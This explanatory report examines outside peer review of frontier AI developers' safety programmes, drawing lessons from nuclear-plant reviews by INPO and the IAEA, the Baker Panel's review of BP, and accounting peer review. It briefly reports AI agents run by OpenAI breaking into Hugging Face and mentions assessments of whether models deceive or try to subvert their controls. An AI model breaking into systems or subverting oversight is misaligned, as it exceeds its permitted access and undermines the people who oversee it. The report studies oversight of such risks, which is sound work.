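# External Peer Review of AI Developers' Safety Programmes

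## What a review of a whole safety programme is

In a programme-level review, outsiders examine everything an organisation does to keep its work safe. In artificial intelligence, the organisations concerned are the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Outsiders already examine these companies' work in narrower ways. An evaluator can test one model for one dangerous capability, for example by giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. A reviewer can instead assess whether the method used in the developer's own study of hacking ability was sound. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, which may measure real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. A programme-level reviewer examines the company that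 ran the study, asking who decided to test for hacking, who picked the exercises, how many days the testers had, who saw the score, and whether any of those people could have delayed the release.

People outside the company cannot answer such questions, and many people inside it cannot either. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the staff who carry out a safety policy know far more than customers, governments and rival companies do, and far more than the company's own board, senior managers and employees on other projects. A review offers all of these groups assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim they cannot check themselves.

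### The safety programme and its documents

A developer's safety programme is all of its safety work taken together. Companies draw the internal lines differently, but the work has eight parts:

- the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tracks and what it will do as its models grow more capable;
- governance, meaning who decides on training and release, what they know when they decide, and who can overrule them;
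- research into why models misbehave and how to prevent it;
- evaluation, the company's own tests of what its models can do and tend to do;
- safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring of the models that staff use internally;
- security against theft of the models and tampering with them;
- incident handling, from noticing a failure to changing something because of it;
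- staffing, which covers the number of people on all this, their skills and their standing in the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third-party audits of AI companies also cover computing hardware. Outsiders would not know by default about a large training job or internal deployment that a company never announced, yet it could carry much of the company's risk.

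They argue for reviewing the whole company because of what they call abstraction errors, in which someone treats a finding about one component as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways this happens. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a test of the flagship may miss a riskier system. The model a reviewer tested in March may be running in June with a new tool or a looser filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a larger piece of software combines many of its actions. Finally, strong defences around the public product offer little protection if an intruder can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a poorly guarded research system,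 because the stolen copy runs without the company's filters. All four errors can occur even when the narrow finding is accurate and nobody lies.

The argument seems right, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a company-level view is hard to achieve. Reviewers with a fixed number of days will also look at each part less closely if they look at all eight.

Much of what a company claims about its programme appears in three documents that are easy to confuse. One of them, the safety framework, sets out the company's promises in advance. The Frontier Model Forum describes most frameworks as working in two stages. First, the company tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company applies safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Homewood and colleagues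 counted 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025, and note that the frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a given time. One early example is Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in 2025 and lists it in its *Progress Report* (2025).

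A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. The main claim might be that a model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons. That claim depends on others, such as that the tests would have revealed such an ability and that the safeguards hold up against a determined user, and those claims are supported by test results. Unlike a risk report, which can conclude that the risk is high, a safety case is meant to support the conclusion that the risk is low enough. Its readers should therefore look for the flaws that tend to come with arguing towards a known answer. The Frontier Model Forum's list of these includes circular reasoning and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

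Reading all three documents closely is not enough to review the programme. Documents describe the design the company intended, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, and practice may differ.

### Peer review, audit, inspection and model evaluation

These four activities differ in who carries them out, the standard used and what follows from a bad result, though people often use their names interchangeably.

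| Activity | Who does it | Measured against | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Practitioners of the same work from other organisations | Their judgement of good practice, often with a written guide | They advise; the organisation decides |
| Audit | A qualified outside party | Fixed criteria: a standard, a law or the organisation's own commitments | The auditor reports which criteria the organisation failed to meet |
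| Inspection | A public authority | The law, or the terms of a licence | The authority can order changes, impose penalties or stop the work |
| Model evaluation | Testers inside or outside the developer | A model's performance on set tasks | The testers report a result; the developer decides what to do |

Unlike journal referees, who judge a finished manuscript, peer reviewers of a safety programme judge an organisation at work, so they also need to talk to its staff and see how they do things. Their advantage over auditors is that they can recognise poor work that breaks no rule. But they tend to share the assumptions of their profession, and in a small field they may know the people whose work they are judging.

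The word "audit" causes the most confusion in AI. Homewood and colleagues use it only for checks against legal obligations, which tend to be more formal and give more assurance, and call checks against voluntary commitments "reviews". Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both. They also want auditors to define their own metrics where the company's are poor, which goes beyond checking against fixed criteria and includes much of what the table calls peer review. This overlap is hard to avoid at present, because an audit needs a standard and AI safety has few settled ones beyond those the companies wrote for themselves. Any AI audit that does more than check whether a company kept its own promises will therefore rely on expert judgement, and its readers need to know who made those judgements.

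Inspection of AI developers' safety programmes barely exists. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires a developer to accept third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Developers invite their reviewers and can refuse to give them documents that an inspector with legal powers can usually insist on seeing.

"Evaluation" is also used loosely. NPR counts assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues define the term to include measuring organisations as well as models. "Model evaluation" is narrower: researchers put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse what it does. A programme-level review can use model evaluation as evidence, for example by re-running one of the company's own tests to check whether the result is the same. Model evaluation has well-known limits.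 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

### Compliance, competence and safety

Reviewers can assess compliance, which is whether the organisation did what its commitments or the law required, and records settle most of that. They can assess competence, which is whether the safety work is good enough to find and reduce the risks it addresses, but this takes someone who could have done the work. They can also ask whether the company's systems are in fact safe. The answer depends on how the models behave in the world, including in situations that nobody has tried yet.

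Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and how the company carries it out are enough to mitigate the risks. Adequacy reviews cover competence and, to some extent, safety. It also helps to distinguish competence from safety, because a careful team with good methods can still miss something.

A company can comply with its safety framework without being competent at safety. Suppose a company called Tarn promises in its framework that before every release it will ask the model 200 questions about dangerous biology, add extra safeguards if the model scores 80 per cent or more, and have a safety committee sign off the result. Its new model answers 142 questions correctly, or 71 per cent. The committee signs off the result, and Tarn releases the model without the extra safeguards. A reviewer who checks the records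 against the framework would find that Tarn kept every promise.

A biologist who has built such tests then reads the transcripts and finds that Tarn tested the version of the model that it had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model refused 40 of the questions, and the scoring script counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model answered the other 160 and got 142 of them right, or 89 per cent. The questions can also be answered from a textbook, and none covers the practical difficulties of laboratory work. The framework did not specify which version to test or how to score a refusal, so Tarn complied with it in full. The testing was still incompetent, and the committee can learn almost nothing from the 71 per cent about what the model knows.

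A company can also do competent work and still be in breach. Tarn would have done so if it had tested an unrestricted version on well-built tasks, found little ability, and released the model a day before the committee met. Such a breach matters even when the tests find little ability, because the next model may be the one the committee would have stopped, and a company that has skipped the step once without consequence can easily skip it again.

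Neither finding shows whether Tarn's model is safe. The model might be useless to an attacker in practice, however well it scores on textbook questions, or dangerous in some way that neither Tarn nor the reviewers thought to test. Readers of a favourable report tend to forget this. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", which Brundage and colleagues describe as the difference between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more modest job that auditors take on. Readers can easily misread a clean compliance finding about an AI developer in the same way, and reviewers can help prevent this by stating which of the three questions they asked.

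### Why demand rose in 2026

Until recently few outsiders asked any of these questions about a whole company. According to the survey by Brundage and colleagues, third-party work at the end of 2025 dealt mostly with what models can do and how they tend to behave, and relatively little with governance or safety culture. Then in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions that followed. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive promised something similar, and six companies signed a White House accord that includes outside assessment of their safety practices. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded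 assessments* named four organisations that would carry out embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. METR and Redwood Research had already tried a smaller version at OpenAI in July and August. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by December 3 the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor before the end of the year.

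The assessments under way each cover part of a programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR has planned broader, periodic assessments of each developer "as an entity" rather than of a single model, but only for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Nobody has yet announced an outside review of all eight parts at one frontier developer.

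Other industries have run whole-organisation reviews for decades. Nuclear operators and oil refiners send practitioners into one another's plants, and accounting firms and public research laboratories have their own versions, which anyone planning a review of an AI developer can study first. To start a review, someone has to order it, pay for it and choose the reviewers. The commissioning party, the reviewers and the company then agree the scope and the criteria, including how much assurance the report should give. The reviewers gather evidence inside the company. They usually test compliance before they judge competence, because the records used to establish compliance are the starting point for judging competence. They then report, and months later somebody has to check whether the company fixed the problems they found.

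## Peer review in nuclear power and oil refining

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission investigated the accident and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter government rules. By December the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sends teams of nuclear professionals to examine its members' plants. Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

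After Three Mile Island, it was in the utilities' own interest to check on one another, because one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament. He describes how poor safety practice was before the accident and regards what he calls the industry's "communitarian" self-regulation afterwards as a surprising success.

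INPO works alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's evaluators judge how well people run the plant, using standards that often go beyond those rules.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO borrows many of its reviewers. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), INPO has about 305 permanent staff. About a third of its technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months, mostly from US utilities. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people during 2025 for short assignments such as a single plant visit. Members pay most of its budget of about $110 million through dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors they own.

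In 2010 a typical INPO review team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and a third were peers from other utilities who came for that visit only. Lending staff costs a utility money, but those people return having seen how other plants solve the same problems. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire permanent staff who know as much as the people they examine.

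A full evaluation at that time took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing data the plant had sent, two weeks on site, and the rest writing the report and going over it with INPO's president. On site, evaluators spend much of their time watching people work. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative for workers at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, described 20 evaluators who followed jobs in all the site's work groups for two weeks. Evaluators also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, observe refuelling, start-ups and fire drills.

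INPO tried a different order of work at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota (USA Communications, *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island*, 2019). The full team spent the first week on site and the second in Atlanta, where it began writing its report. A smaller team returned to the plant in the third week to validate the findings.

The evaluators compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas of a plant's work. These range from technical areas such as maintenance, chemistry and radiological protection to cross-departmental ones such as how well the plant learns from its own mistakes. INPO writes the criteria with the industry's help but does not adjust them for an individual utility's circumstances, such as a labour agreement that makes a criterion hard to meet. An older NRC paper describes additional detailed instructions on what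 to look for, which INPO gave to its evaluators but withheld from the utilities, so plants knew the criteria but not exactly how evaluators would check them.

INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is substantially reduced). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to 1983, when INPO first gave each chief executive an overall assessment of the plant. That assessment relied on the judgement of team managers and senior staff, and INPO turned it into a number only later. Plants with a 1 or a 2 tend to have strong leaders and to be self-critical. Those with a 3 or a 4 may have weak day-to-day operations, widespread equipment problems or staff who lack basic knowledge. In 2010 about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

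The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. Evaluators share hunches as well as findings there, so that the utility can deal with a problem before it affects the plant. The written report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and in 2007 it also included the corrective actions the utility had promised. Later teams check whether those actions worked.

INPO and its members keep the report confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know that what they say will be used privately and constructively. It shares lessons from one plant with the others without naming the plant. Some grades get out anyway. For example, Bradshaw's note to union members gave Nine Mile Point's grade as a 2.

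A utility could easily ignore a confidential report, so INPO relies on pressure from other chief executives. As of 2010, the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities met once a year in a private room, where INPO's president told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not name the rest. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO at the time, said that tough language, numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates were among the things that hold members to account.

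Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual run by the plant owners, insures them against damage and lost output. It charges lower premiums to sites with good grades in INPO's assessments. As of 2010, no utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might well have lost its cover. If a utility does not respond to INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never needed to do as of 2007.

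Philadelphia Electric came under this pressure in the 1980s. From December 1984 INPO reported pervasive safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. People in the industry came to see Peach Bottom as a symbol of INPO's power, although INPO's complaints had not been enough to close the plant without a regulator that had legal powers.

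INPO has since begun to match its effort to each plant's record. In 2021 it replaced half of its full evaluations with shorter visits, which have a basic team of only four. Between visits, a monitoring leader follows the data from about six plants and looks for early signs of decline. This saves well-run plants a great deal of time, but a plant with an undeserved good reputation may get the smallest team.

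### Reviews by WANO and the IAEA

Plants in other countries have similar reviews through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* says the programme began in 1991 and grew out of INPO's. By early 2000, half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted a review. In the United States, the two programmes now overlap almost completely. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four worldwide. WANO reviews by teams of 18 to 25 people alternate with INPO's shorter visits.

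The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members are governments, reviews nuclear safety against its own published standards. Its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) examine how staff run a plant. The IAEA has also drawn on these missions to advise plants on how to assess themselves. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's nuclear regulator.

| Review | Who asks for it | Who sees the report | When a team returns |
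|---|---|---|---|
| WANO review of a plant | The operator, as a member of WANO | The operator; in the United States, also INPO and the insurer | After about four years in the United States, with an INPO visit halfway |
| OSART mission to a plant | The country's government | The government and the plant, and often the public later | Usually within about 18 months |
| IRRS mission to a regulator | The country's government | The government and the regulator; Japan's reports are also public | When the government invites a follow-up; in Japan, four years after the 2016 mission |

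IAEA missions are more open than INPO's evaluations, but the reviewers have less power. A government invites them and has a large say in the scope of the review. Insurers don't adjust premiums in response, and nobody has to explain a bad grade to other regulators.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In 2002, staff at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel. INPO evaluated each US plant about every two years, so its teams must have visited Davis-Besse several times in the preceding decade. In a 2007 account, INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture and called the discovery a defining moment for the industry. The account does not include the plant's earlier grades or anything evaluators had written about the corrosion or the culture.

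Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it whether the evaluators missed the signs or noticed them but failed to make the utility act. This matters to anyone who wants to copy INPO, because missing the signs calls for better evaluators, while failing to make the utility act calls for stronger pressure. Confidentiality protects frank conversation during reviews, but it also makes it hard for others to learn from the review system's mistakes.

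INPO has published the changes it made. In 2002 it recommended that managers and supervisors at every US plant discuss the case, and that plants periodically assess their own respect for safety and resolve any abnormal reading that nobody could readily explain. Its teams then checked what each plant had done. In 2003 it began specialist visits on corrosion and leaks in the parts of the reactor that hold coolant under pressure. It had run similar visits for steam generators since 1996, so it already knew that a team reviewing a whole plant in two weeks may need help from specialists in one system. In 2004 the industry set out eight principles of safety culture, and in 2005 it made them part of the performance objectives. By 2007 INPO thought that plants were finding corrosion before it caused leaks.

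Less than four years before an earthquake and tsunami led to reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, an IRRS team reviewed Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The review is public. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes how a small group went to Tokyo in February 2007 to go through NISA's self-assessment and choose the issues. The main team of ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff members followed for six days in June. They interviewed officials, visited a nuclear plant and watched an inspection. Japan had asked for a review of power plant safety that excluded radiation protection. The IAEA described such missions as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another.

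NISA was part of an agency that promoted nuclear energy, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Critics attacked this weakness after the accident, but the team had already examined it. IAEA standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of anyone who promotes the technology. The team concluded that NISA met this requirement, and suggested only that Japanese law could reflect its independence more clearly in future.

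The team's firmer advice was for Japan to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. The team also wanted NISA to pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents, plan its future staffing, and keep its relations with industry "frank and open yet formal". But it praised NISA's thorough investigation of past events, and its summary gave readers little reason to conclude that Japan needed a new regulator.

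After the accident, an IAEA team reviewed the safety checks that NISA had ordered at Japanese plants. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*, the team recommended that NISA eventually require operators to develop comprehensive programmes for managing severe accidents. In 2012 Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. An IAEA IRRS team visited for 12 days in January 2016 and found that the new regulator was independent and open but needed more technical competence (IAEA, 2016).

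It also called for stronger inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted on it, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). In January 2020, more than twelve years after the first warning, the follow-up team found that Japan had strengthened its inspections (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*). The new regulator posted both of the IAEA's reports on its website: *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) and *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to Japan* (2020).

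Peer review failed in two ways in Japan. The reviewers judged the regulator's independence too generously, and nobody made the government act on the inspection problem they did raise. A tougher review might not have prevented the accident, but a polite team with six days and no power to force a response was unlikely to change much.

### Evidence that peer review improves safety

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible power over a year and shut down automatically about seven times. When World Nuclear News published *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor produced about 91 per cent and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Ellis partly credited INPO's approach for these improvements.

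Peer review is only one of several possible causes of the trend in these figures. The government also became much stricter with the industry. *Uranium Triangle (2022)* credits safety gains at US plants to the end of the favourable regulation and politics that the industry had enjoyed since the 1950s. Owners also had a financial reason to improve, because a plant that keeps running sells more electricity. Since every nuclear utility joined INPO, researchers have no US plants without peer review to use as a comparison.

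INPO's grades do not solve the problem, because they are confidential and INPO has raised its standards over the years. A 2 in 2007 stood for better performance than a 2 in 1990. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which can show how pressure among utilities works and whether people in the industry take it seriously, but not how many accidents it prevented. Output and shutdown figures cannot show that either, because severe accidents are too rare for anyone to detect a change in their number.

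INPO began a smaller programme of specialist visits in 2004, after failures of plants' main generators had doubled between 1999 and 2003. Performance improved and INPO suspended the visits, but it resumed monitoring in 2016 because new reliability problems had appeared. The improvement is weak evidence that the visits worked. Unplanned shutdowns from generator faults had risen from about two a year to about five across the industry, and a number that small would probably have fallen after a few bad years anyway.

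Peer review probably helped, given how seriously chief executives took the grades and how many specific faults the teams found. But nobody has measured how much, so a developer or government that cites INPO's record as proof overstates the evidence.

### The Baker Panel's review of BP

Oil refining provides an example of a one-time review by a panel formed only for that purpose. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In August, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, issued an urgent recommendation that led BP to form an independent panel. BP paid for it. Accounts differ on who chose its members. Reliable Plant reported that BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the panel in October 2005, but according to an advisory from the Department of Energy (2007), the board of directors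 did. The difference matters because the panel had to judge BP's leadership, and if Browne appointed it, he chose the people who would evaluate him.

James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led the 11-member BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Its members included Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies why complex systems fail; Dennis Hendershot, a specialist in chemical process safety; Glenn Erwin, from the steelworkers' union; and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Others, such as the former senator Slade Gorton, came from politics. An INPO team consists almost entirely of people who do the same work as those under review. Baker's panel had fewer such peers but more public standing, which it needed after an accident had damaged trust in BP.

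The panel's remit covered BP's safety culture and the company's oversight of safety management at its five US refineries, in Texas, California, Indiana, Ohio and Washington. Panel members visited the refineries, and the panel surveyed workers about their attitudes to safety. A survey reaches many more people than interviews and lets them answer without a manager in the room.

The panel's 374-page report, published on January 16, 2007, described "material deficiencies" at all five refineries and made ten recommendations. It focused on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks in equipment that handles dangerous materials. Izundu reported that BP had reduced personal injuries, such as those from falls, and had taken the lower injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But a refinery with few falls can still have a corroded pipe full of flammable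 liquid. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating fewer offensive replies from its chatbot as evidence that its controls on autonomous agents work.

The panel also examined BP's own safety audits and found that the auditors had mainly checked whether the refineries had the legally required management systems, and had paid less attention to how well those systems worked. An auditor might, for example, record that a refinery had a schedule for testing pressure-relief valves without asking how many tests were overdue. Despite these audits, BP did not know how well it was managing its most dangerous equipment.

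The panel put much of the responsibility on senior management. According to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), it concluded that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety or made it a core value at the refineries. BP announced the same day that it would implement the recommendations. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. Chemical Processing noted that the panel had meant its report for a wider audience than BP. Within three months, the Department of Energy was recommending the report's lessons to its own facilities. INPO also spreads lessons to other plants, but outsiders never see which plant had the problem or how bad it was.

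The panel did not investigate the Texas City explosion or any other past event, as Process Engineering's *BP to act on damning Texas City report* (2007) points out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and found failings at all levels of the corporation. It called for another director with expertise in process safety, better reporting of incidents and new measures of safety performance. This division of labour was sensible, but it meant that the panel's report did not explain exactly why 15 people died.

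The panel's remit also covered only the refineries. In April 2010, a well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The disaster shows that a careful review of one part of a company can guarantee little about the rest. It does not show that the panel's findings were wrong, because the panel had not examined offshore drilling.

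### What AI developers share with these industries

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear utilities in that an accident at one harms all the others. Only OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but six companies signed the White House accord that followed. The developers also employ many of the people who best understand the technology, as the utilities did in 1979.

AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities. Few US utilities compete for the same customers, and their plants use a small number of designs, so an engineer on loan learns little that could hurt the plant's owner. A researcher on loan from Anthropic to examine Google DeepMind might see an unreleased training method. People in the oil industry had similar concerns in 2010, when the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Executives also needed assurance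 that cooperating on safety would not break antitrust law. AI developers have so far chosen nonprofits and consulting firms as embedded assessors instead of one another's staff. This avoids much of the problem, but such assessors may have less experience training the largest models.

INPO's evaluators can refer to performance objectives that the industry has revised for more than 40 years. AI developers have no shared equivalent, and their technology changes faster. A nuclear plant is much the same when a team returns after two years, but in that time an AI developer may have replaced its models several times and given them new capabilities.

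AI developers also have no mutual insurer that reads every review and charges more after a bad one. Without one, a developer that ignores its reviewers faces no penalty unless customers, investors or the government find out. Who sees the report therefore matters more for AI than for nuclear power, where a confidential grade already has financial consequences.

The most serious gap is probably the lack of a strong regulator, since no authority can yet close a frontier AI developer for ignoring its peers. In nuclear power, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that INPO discovers, and the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant after years of complaints from INPO. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) quotes Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, as saying that a body like INPO would need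 to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

For now, the Baker Panel is the closer model for a review of an AI developer. After an accident, a public agency pressed one company to accept outside reviewers. The company paid the reviewers, gave them access to its sites and staff, and had to respond to their public report. The review didn't need a standing institute, shared insurance or industry-wide grades.

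## Peer review of accounting firms and public research laboratories

American accounting firms review one another every three years, whether or not anything has gone wrong, unlike the Baker Panel, which reviewed BP once, after an explosion. An auditor checks that a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves. In a peer review, an accountant from another firm checks whether the auditor did that work properly.

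The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main membership body, runs the peer review programme for accounting firms. AICPA staff estimated that about 27,000 firms were subject to review, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015). Most state licensing boards require firms that do audits to take part. Public research agencies instead review their laboratories by asking outside scientists to judge the quality of the research.

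### How the AICPA reviews an accounting firm

A firm that does audits has a "system review" every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm chooses and pays its reviewer. The Indiana CPA Society's *Peer Review For CPA Firms* has a search tool for finding one.

The reviewer begins with the firm's quality controls, the policies and habits meant to make every audit reliable. For example, the reviewer asks how the firm makes sure that its auditors own no shares in the companies they audit and have the right training for each job, and that it turns away work it cannot do competently. The reviewer also asks who inside the firm checks that these controls are followed.

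Next, the reviewer picks a sample of audits, reads the working papers and talks to the staff who did them. The reviewer deliberately picks more from the kinds of work where mistakes are likely or would do the most harm, and must include an audit of an employee benefit plan if the firm does any. The sample normally comes from a single year, as Withum's *Peer Review Readiness Tune Up* (2019) explains, so work from the other two years usually is not reviewed.

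When an audit falls short, the reviewer tries to trace the fault to the firm's controls. Suppose an auditor never checked whether the goods in a client's accounts were in its warehouse. The firm's checklist may have left out that step, or a partner may have signed the file without reading it. Either weakness could affect audits outside the sample, so a reviewer who has read ten files can draw conclusions about the firm's other two hundred.

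The AICPA relaxed some of these procedures in May 2022. According to the Illinois CPA Society, reviewers now assess the risk to decide how much work to do at the firm's office, and they no longer have to select one audit by surprise. The changes save travel and staff time, but they give firms a better chance to tidy up their files before the reviewer sees them.

The reviewer then gives the whole firm one of three grades. A pass means the firm's controls are well designed and staff follow them closely enough to give reasonable confidence in its work. A pass with deficiencies means the same, except for specific weaknesses. A fail means the controls do not give reasonable confidence. These grades replaced "unmodified", "modified" and "adverse" (Journal of Accountancy, 2008). Reviewers record lesser problems on a separate form, to which the firm replies.

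A reviewer cannot issue the result alone. At the Minnesota society, according to MNCPA's *The latest from peer review*, a technical reviewer inspects the file, and a committee then accepts the report or settles any dispute. The AICPA checks whether the state bodies follow its procedures and reviewers follow its standards.

Firms that fail a review or are found to have deficiencies usually have to take corrective action, such as extra training or paying an outsider to check their next few audits. The AICPA (2026) lists separate plans that it can require for lesser problems. A firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its place in the programme and, in many states, its right to do audits.

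### The Labor Department's check on peer review

US law requires most employee benefit plans with more than 100 members to have an annual audit. In 2013 and 2014, the Department of Labor examined the quality of these audits itself and compared its findings with the auditors' peer reviews, a direct test that few other review systems have had.

The department sampled 400 of the 81,162 audits that plans had filed for 2011, covering the work of 232 firms. It oversampled firms that did few such audits, because earlier studies had found the most faults in their work, and weighted the results to correct for this. Its staff read the working papers and compared them with the AICPA's own guide to auditing benefit plans.

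The department estimated that 39 per cent of all benefit-plan audits (95 per cent confidence interval, 32 to 46 per cent) had major deficiencies, meaning faults serious enough for it to reject the plan's annual filing. The affected plans held $653 billion and had 22.5 million members. Among firms that audited only one or two plans a year, 76 per cent of the audits had major deficiencies, compared with 12 per cent among the firms that audited the most plans.

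Many of the firms responsible for these audits had clean peer reviews.

| Benefit-plan audits the firm did per year | Audits examined | With major deficiencies | Deficient audits by firms with a clean peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95 | 72 | 49 |
| 3–5 | 95 | 65 | 55 |
| 6–24 | 95 | 64 | 60 |
| 25–99 | 65 | 27 | 26 |
| 100–749 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 750 or more | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 234 | 194 |

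In the smallest group, firms with clean reviews did 49 of the 72 deficient audits, or 68 per cent. The department's text understates this share as 52 per cent, which is 49 as a percentage of all 95 audits in the group. Across the whole sample, firms with clean reviews did 194 of the 234 deficient audits, or 83 per cent.

A clean peer review therefore did not guarantee a sound benefit-plan audit. Peer reviewers may have looked at different audits than the department did, but this explanation is weak for a firm that audits only one or two plans, because its reviewer had to look at one of them.

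The department went further and concluded that peer review had not improved audit quality, but its study had no comparable group of firms without peer review, so it could not establish this. The department also did not report how many of the sound audits came from firms with clean reviews. If nearly all of them did, a poor grade might still have been a useful warning, even though a clean review did not guarantee a sound audit.

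Peer reviewers' results later improved. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) found major deficiencies in 30 per cent of audits for 2020. Accounting Today's *Major deficiencies found in 30% of benefit plan audits* reports that peer reviewers had found deficiencies in only 5 per cent of audits in 2015, but now found them at the same rate as the department. This is encouraging, although the two groups may have found fault with different audits.

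Part of the improvement may have come from inexperienced firms giving up the work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *DOL report points out deficiencies in employee benefit plan audits*, the number of firms doing fewer than six benefit-plan audits a year fell by half between the two studies, from 5,203 to 2,589. The AICPA partly credits its own programmes, including peer review, for this drop. Driving out firms that should not be doing these audits is useful, but it is different from teaching them to audit well.

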